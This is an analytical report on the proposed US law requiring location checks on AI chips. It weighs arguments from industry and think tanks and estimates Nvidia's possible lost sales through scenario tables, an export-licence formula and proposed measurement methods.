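Nvidia has opposed mandatory features and says that the proposals alone discouraged Chinese customers. Its position has softened. Its technical objections were never as firm as those of its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in March 2026 called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could of course track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

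The remaining objection is that buyers would lose trust. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that American chips could come to look like instruments of US regulation. Suppliers in Europe and Israel could then win customers by appearing more neutral, even with inferior products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects some countries to turn to Chinese firms. It also fears that attackers could exploit the location function, including on chips used by American and allied governments.

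The engineering costs alone would not cause a large penalty. CSIS estimates that a software-based system would need an update costing less than $1 million and a server network costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is about 0.003% of Nvidia's current annualised data-centre revenue. CSIS says that chipmakers worry more about how buyers in sensitive markets would view the features than about the technical cost.

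CSIS compares the bill with the case of the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or decided against. Their reasons included American control through the aircraft's software, but also rising costs and a wish for independence. The F-35 case is a better warning about renewable licences than about location checks, because an air force worries mainly that it could not fly the aircraft without American support.

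Both groups also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 and that gave law enforcement access to encrypted communications. CSIS says foreign firms sold alternatives and American companies suffered commercial losses, but gives no sales figures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that only one commercial phone included the chip. Buyers clearly didn't want it, but if hardly any products contained it, it probably caused few lost sales.

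### The supporters' reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a narrow location check would give buyers little reason to worry. The software would estimate a chip's location without reading its data or slowing it down. The owner would control the software, and companies would hold the location records, telling the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Nvidia and its customers already collect more revealing information, such as power use.

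The campaign group also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, which overstates the clause in the July 2025 redraft. Under that clause, the Act merely does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. The clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding one, or the government from demanding one under another law. The redraft also let the department verify a chip's location itself and keep a record of each chip's user. A foreign buyer's lawyers would probably notice both points.

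Some advocates of governance features want more than location checks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, called in 2024 for controls similar to RAND's, under which users would also report processing data to manufacturers, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The arguments for a narrow location check do not apply to such features, and a buyer who expects them to follow may object to the location check for that reason.

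None of these groups backs its sales prediction with an estimate, a survey of buyers or purchasing data. Three companies that develop location technology claimed in a letter to Congress that the bill would bring higher sales, faster export approvals and larger contracts, but they did not say how much higher sales would be. The companies acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit from the bill, according to Sputnik's Chinese edition, which was relaying an NBC News report.

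### An illustrative range

The simplest estimate is Nvidia's annual sales to the affected buyers multiplied by the share of those sales it would lose. Both numbers are uncertain. Companies based in China and Hong Kong bought $18.5 billion of Nvidia's products in the year to July 2026, but that figure includes gaming chips and equipment for use elsewhere.

For the wider market, the table's estimates are based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue from August to October 2026, multiplied by four to give an annual rate of about $430 billion. The assumed share from foreign buyers whose chips would need the feature is 10%, 25% or 40%.

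The three rates of loss come from the debate over cloud computing after 2013. The near-zero case, 0.4%, is roughly Forrester's estimate of lost cloud revenue as a share of what American providers could have expected to earn abroad. The 13% and 27% cases are Castro's low and high assumptions for 2016. All three are scenarios, not forecasts for chips, and nobody observed losses of 13% or 27% even in the cloud market.

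| Annual sales affected | Near zero (0.4%) | 13% lost | 27% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies based in China and Hong Kong: $18.5bn | $0.1bn | $2.4bn | $5.0bn |
| 10% of data-centre revenue: $43bn | $0.2bn | $6bn | $12bn |
| 25% of data-centre revenue: $108bn | $0.4bn | $14bn | $29bn |
| 40% of data-centre revenue: $172bn | $0.7bn | $22bn | $46bn |

Because the range is so wide, the table mainly shows what an analyst has to assume to reach a given figure. A penalty of $29 billion a year, for example, requires a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales to be affected and those buyers to move more than a quarter of their spending elsewhere. The later European cloud figures make a loss on that scale hard to believe, even for services whose providers had to hand over customers' data by law.

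Cisco's results provide a loss rate based on actual hardware sales. In fiscal 2014, its Chinese orders did worse than its orders from emerging markets as a whole, by an amount equal to about 6.5% of its earlier Chinese business. Applied to $108 billion of affected sales, that rate gives a loss of about $7 billion. The rate is probably too high for most countries because it comes from a market where the government was hostile to American suppliers and includes orders lost to official retaliation.

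A law could also affect sales of other chips, for example if buyers came to distrust everything Nvidia made. The table excludes that effect and any effect on AMD and other American chipmakers.

### The assumptions that matter most

Buyers can leave only if someone else sells suitable chips. The bill applies to categories of chip rather than to particular companies, so switching from Nvidia to AMD would not avoid the check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China currently lacks the capacity to meet world demand. If buyers responsible for 13% of the $108 billion wanted to leave, but buyers representing only a quarter of that spending could find an adequate foreign chip, the loss would be $3.5 billion instead of $14 billion.

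A shortage of Nvidia's chips would hide even that loss. Faisal reported that demand still exceeded supply in late November 2026, so another customer would probably buy any chips a distrustful buyer gave up. Nvidia's revenue would not fall until supply caught up. By then, the buyers who had left might have helped a rival improve its products, so the loss could be larger than the first few years of sales suggested.

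The penalty also depends on whether foreign rivals have to include the same feature. The July 2025 redraft would have let the Commerce Department extend its rules to foreign chips through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. This would remove much of the advantage of a European or Israeli design if its maker relied on such technology. The rule would have less effect on Huawei, which already works under severe American restrictions. To address this, the redraft would also have let the department waive the requirements if large numbers of foreign chips were undermining the Act's goals.

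Disclosing governance features would probably reduce the penalty, though by an unknown amount. The losses after 2013 followed the exposure of secret programmes, which gave customers reason to doubt their suppliers' other claims. If a location check is disclosed, a buyer can read its terms, inspect the software and decide whether the chip is still worth its price. Fleet Intelligence, for example, is open source, so customers can examine its code, but they have no comparable way to confirm that the chip itself has no undisclosed features.

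Disclosure also has a drawback, because a hostile government can cite a law that openly requires location checks. China's regulator mentioned American tracking proposals when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, although Congress had passed none of them. A secret feature would avoid that problem until somebody found it. After that, every denial of a backdoor would be harder to believe, even from companies that had never installed one.

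Governments are likely to react more strongly than private companies, especially when buying for defence or public administration. If governments account for 10% of the affected sales and cut their purchases by 27%, while private buyers cut theirs by 0.4%, the combined loss is about 3%, or $3.3 billion on sales of $108 billion. The loss could be many times larger if governments also told private companies to stop buying. Nvidia's H20 sales, for example, were close to zero after the Chinese authorities discouraged purchases. But most of that additional loss would result from official policy and would not count as part of the market penalty.

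### When the alternative is no licence

The calculations so far assume that Nvidia could have sold the same chips without the feature. This is reasonable for a customer in an allied country that the United States would let buy them anyway. It is wrong if the United States would refuse to license the chips without the feature. Nvidia would then have sold nothing, so any sale with the feature is a gain.

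The net effect depends on how many sales the government would approve with and without the feature:

**Net effect = D × [p₁ × (1 − q) − p₀]**

Here D is the value of the chips buyers would order if they needed no licence and the chips had no governance feature. The government approves a share p₀ of those orders without the feature and p₁ with it, and q is the share of approved sales lost because buyers dislike the feature. The table uses invented approval rates for a country where D is $10 billion.

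| Approved without the feature | Approved with it | Lost to distrust | Sales without the feature | Sales with it | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 13% | $9.0bn | $7.8bn | −$1.2bn |
| 50% | 90% | 13% | $5.0bn | $7.8bn | +$2.8bn |
| 50% | 90% | 27% | $5.0bn | $6.6bn | +$1.6bn |
| None | 90% | 27% | None | $6.6bn | +$6.6bn |

If the feature raised the approval rate from 50% to 90%, Nvidia would have to lose more than 44% of its approved sales to distrust before the feature reduced its revenue. If the approval rate did not change, any sales lost to distrust would reduce its revenue.

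*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that supporters expect this kind of gain in Southeast Asia, because they believe checks would let American firms sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would end up in China. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval. Its head of sales called the new export rules "another hurdle" and said it was too early to know whether they would slow business.

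It is much less certain that the government would approve more exports in return. Early versions of the bill stated that verification "may help" make export controls more flexible and directed the Commerce Department to recommend changes, but they did not guarantee anyone a licence. If the department required location checks but kept approving the same exports, the outcome would resemble the first row of the table.

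The gain also exists only relative to sales under the export restrictions. In the second row, sales with the feature are $2.8 billion higher than they would be under the restrictions alone, but $2.2 billion lower than they would be with neither the restrictions nor the feature. It would be accurate for Nvidia to call the first figure a benefit of location checks, and for an opponent of export controls to call the second the cost of those controls.

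The proposed ban would rule out licences for Blackwell chips in China, even for buyers who agreed to location checks. The checks would therefore bring neither a gain nor a measurable penalty there while the ban lasted.

### Data that could measure the penalty

Nvidia's new requirement could provide the first useful evidence, because it covers neoclouds outside the United States but not other foreign customers. A researcher could compare the two groups' orders before and after the requirement starts. If orders from the neoclouds grow by 20% and orders from similar foreign customers grow by 30%, the neoclouds' orders are about 8% lower than if they had also grown by 30% (1.20 / 1.30 ≈ 0.92).

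Several other changes could confuse that comparison. Nvidia also demands lists of neoclouds' customers before it allocates chips, and it reportedly wants foreign providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a reaction that this threshold "will definitely hurt business". The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect in the same month. If the neoclouds buy less in 2027, it may be because they have lost Chinese tenants, not because they trust Nvidia less.

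Introducing the requirement in stages would help to separate these causes. If Nvidia started in Malaysia six months before Thailand, and chose the order at random, the difference between the two countries would be much better evidence of the requirement's effect. Staggering the start across many data centres instead of two countries would make chance differences between customers matter less. The researcher would need to count what customers asked to buy, because shipments during a shortage mostly reflect how Nvidia divided its supply.

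The comparison should also allow for smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. Nvidia was presumably paid when it first sold those chips to an apparently legitimate customer. If location checks stopped the smuggling, Nvidia would lose some of that revenue, and a researcher could mistakenly attribute the drop to lost trust. The estimated value of the smuggled chips is about the same as the $7 billion loss implied by Cisco's results.

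A penalty could appear in prices even if sales did not fall. If buyers pay $40,000 for a chip without location checks and $39,000 for the same model with them, the checks reduce the price by 2.5%. On $108 billion of sales, that would cost Nvidia $2.7 billion a year, nearly all of it profit. For a fair comparison, the two chips would have to be available at the same time in the same country. Comparing a Blackwell chip that has signed location reports with an older H200 that lacks them would mainly measure the difference in performance.

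Public tenders could show whether governments are willing to act on their concerns. A researcher could count how many tenders exclude chips that report their location, or require the supplier to prove that no foreign authority can disable the chips. The researcher would also need to record the winning bid, its price and the losing bidders, because a ministry might write a strict clause and then exempt Nvidia.

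Surveys would be quicker, but respondents can express distrust and then carry on buying, as happened after 2013. A survey could ask companies to choose between pairs of chips that differ in price, speed, delivery time and governance features, rather than ask whether location checks would make them less likely to buy American chips. Their choices would show how large a discount they wanted before accepting a location check, and how much larger it had to be for a renewable licence. The survey should separate government from private buyers and include countries with easy access to Chinese chips. Asking the same companies a year later what they had bought would show whether their stated choices predicted their orders.
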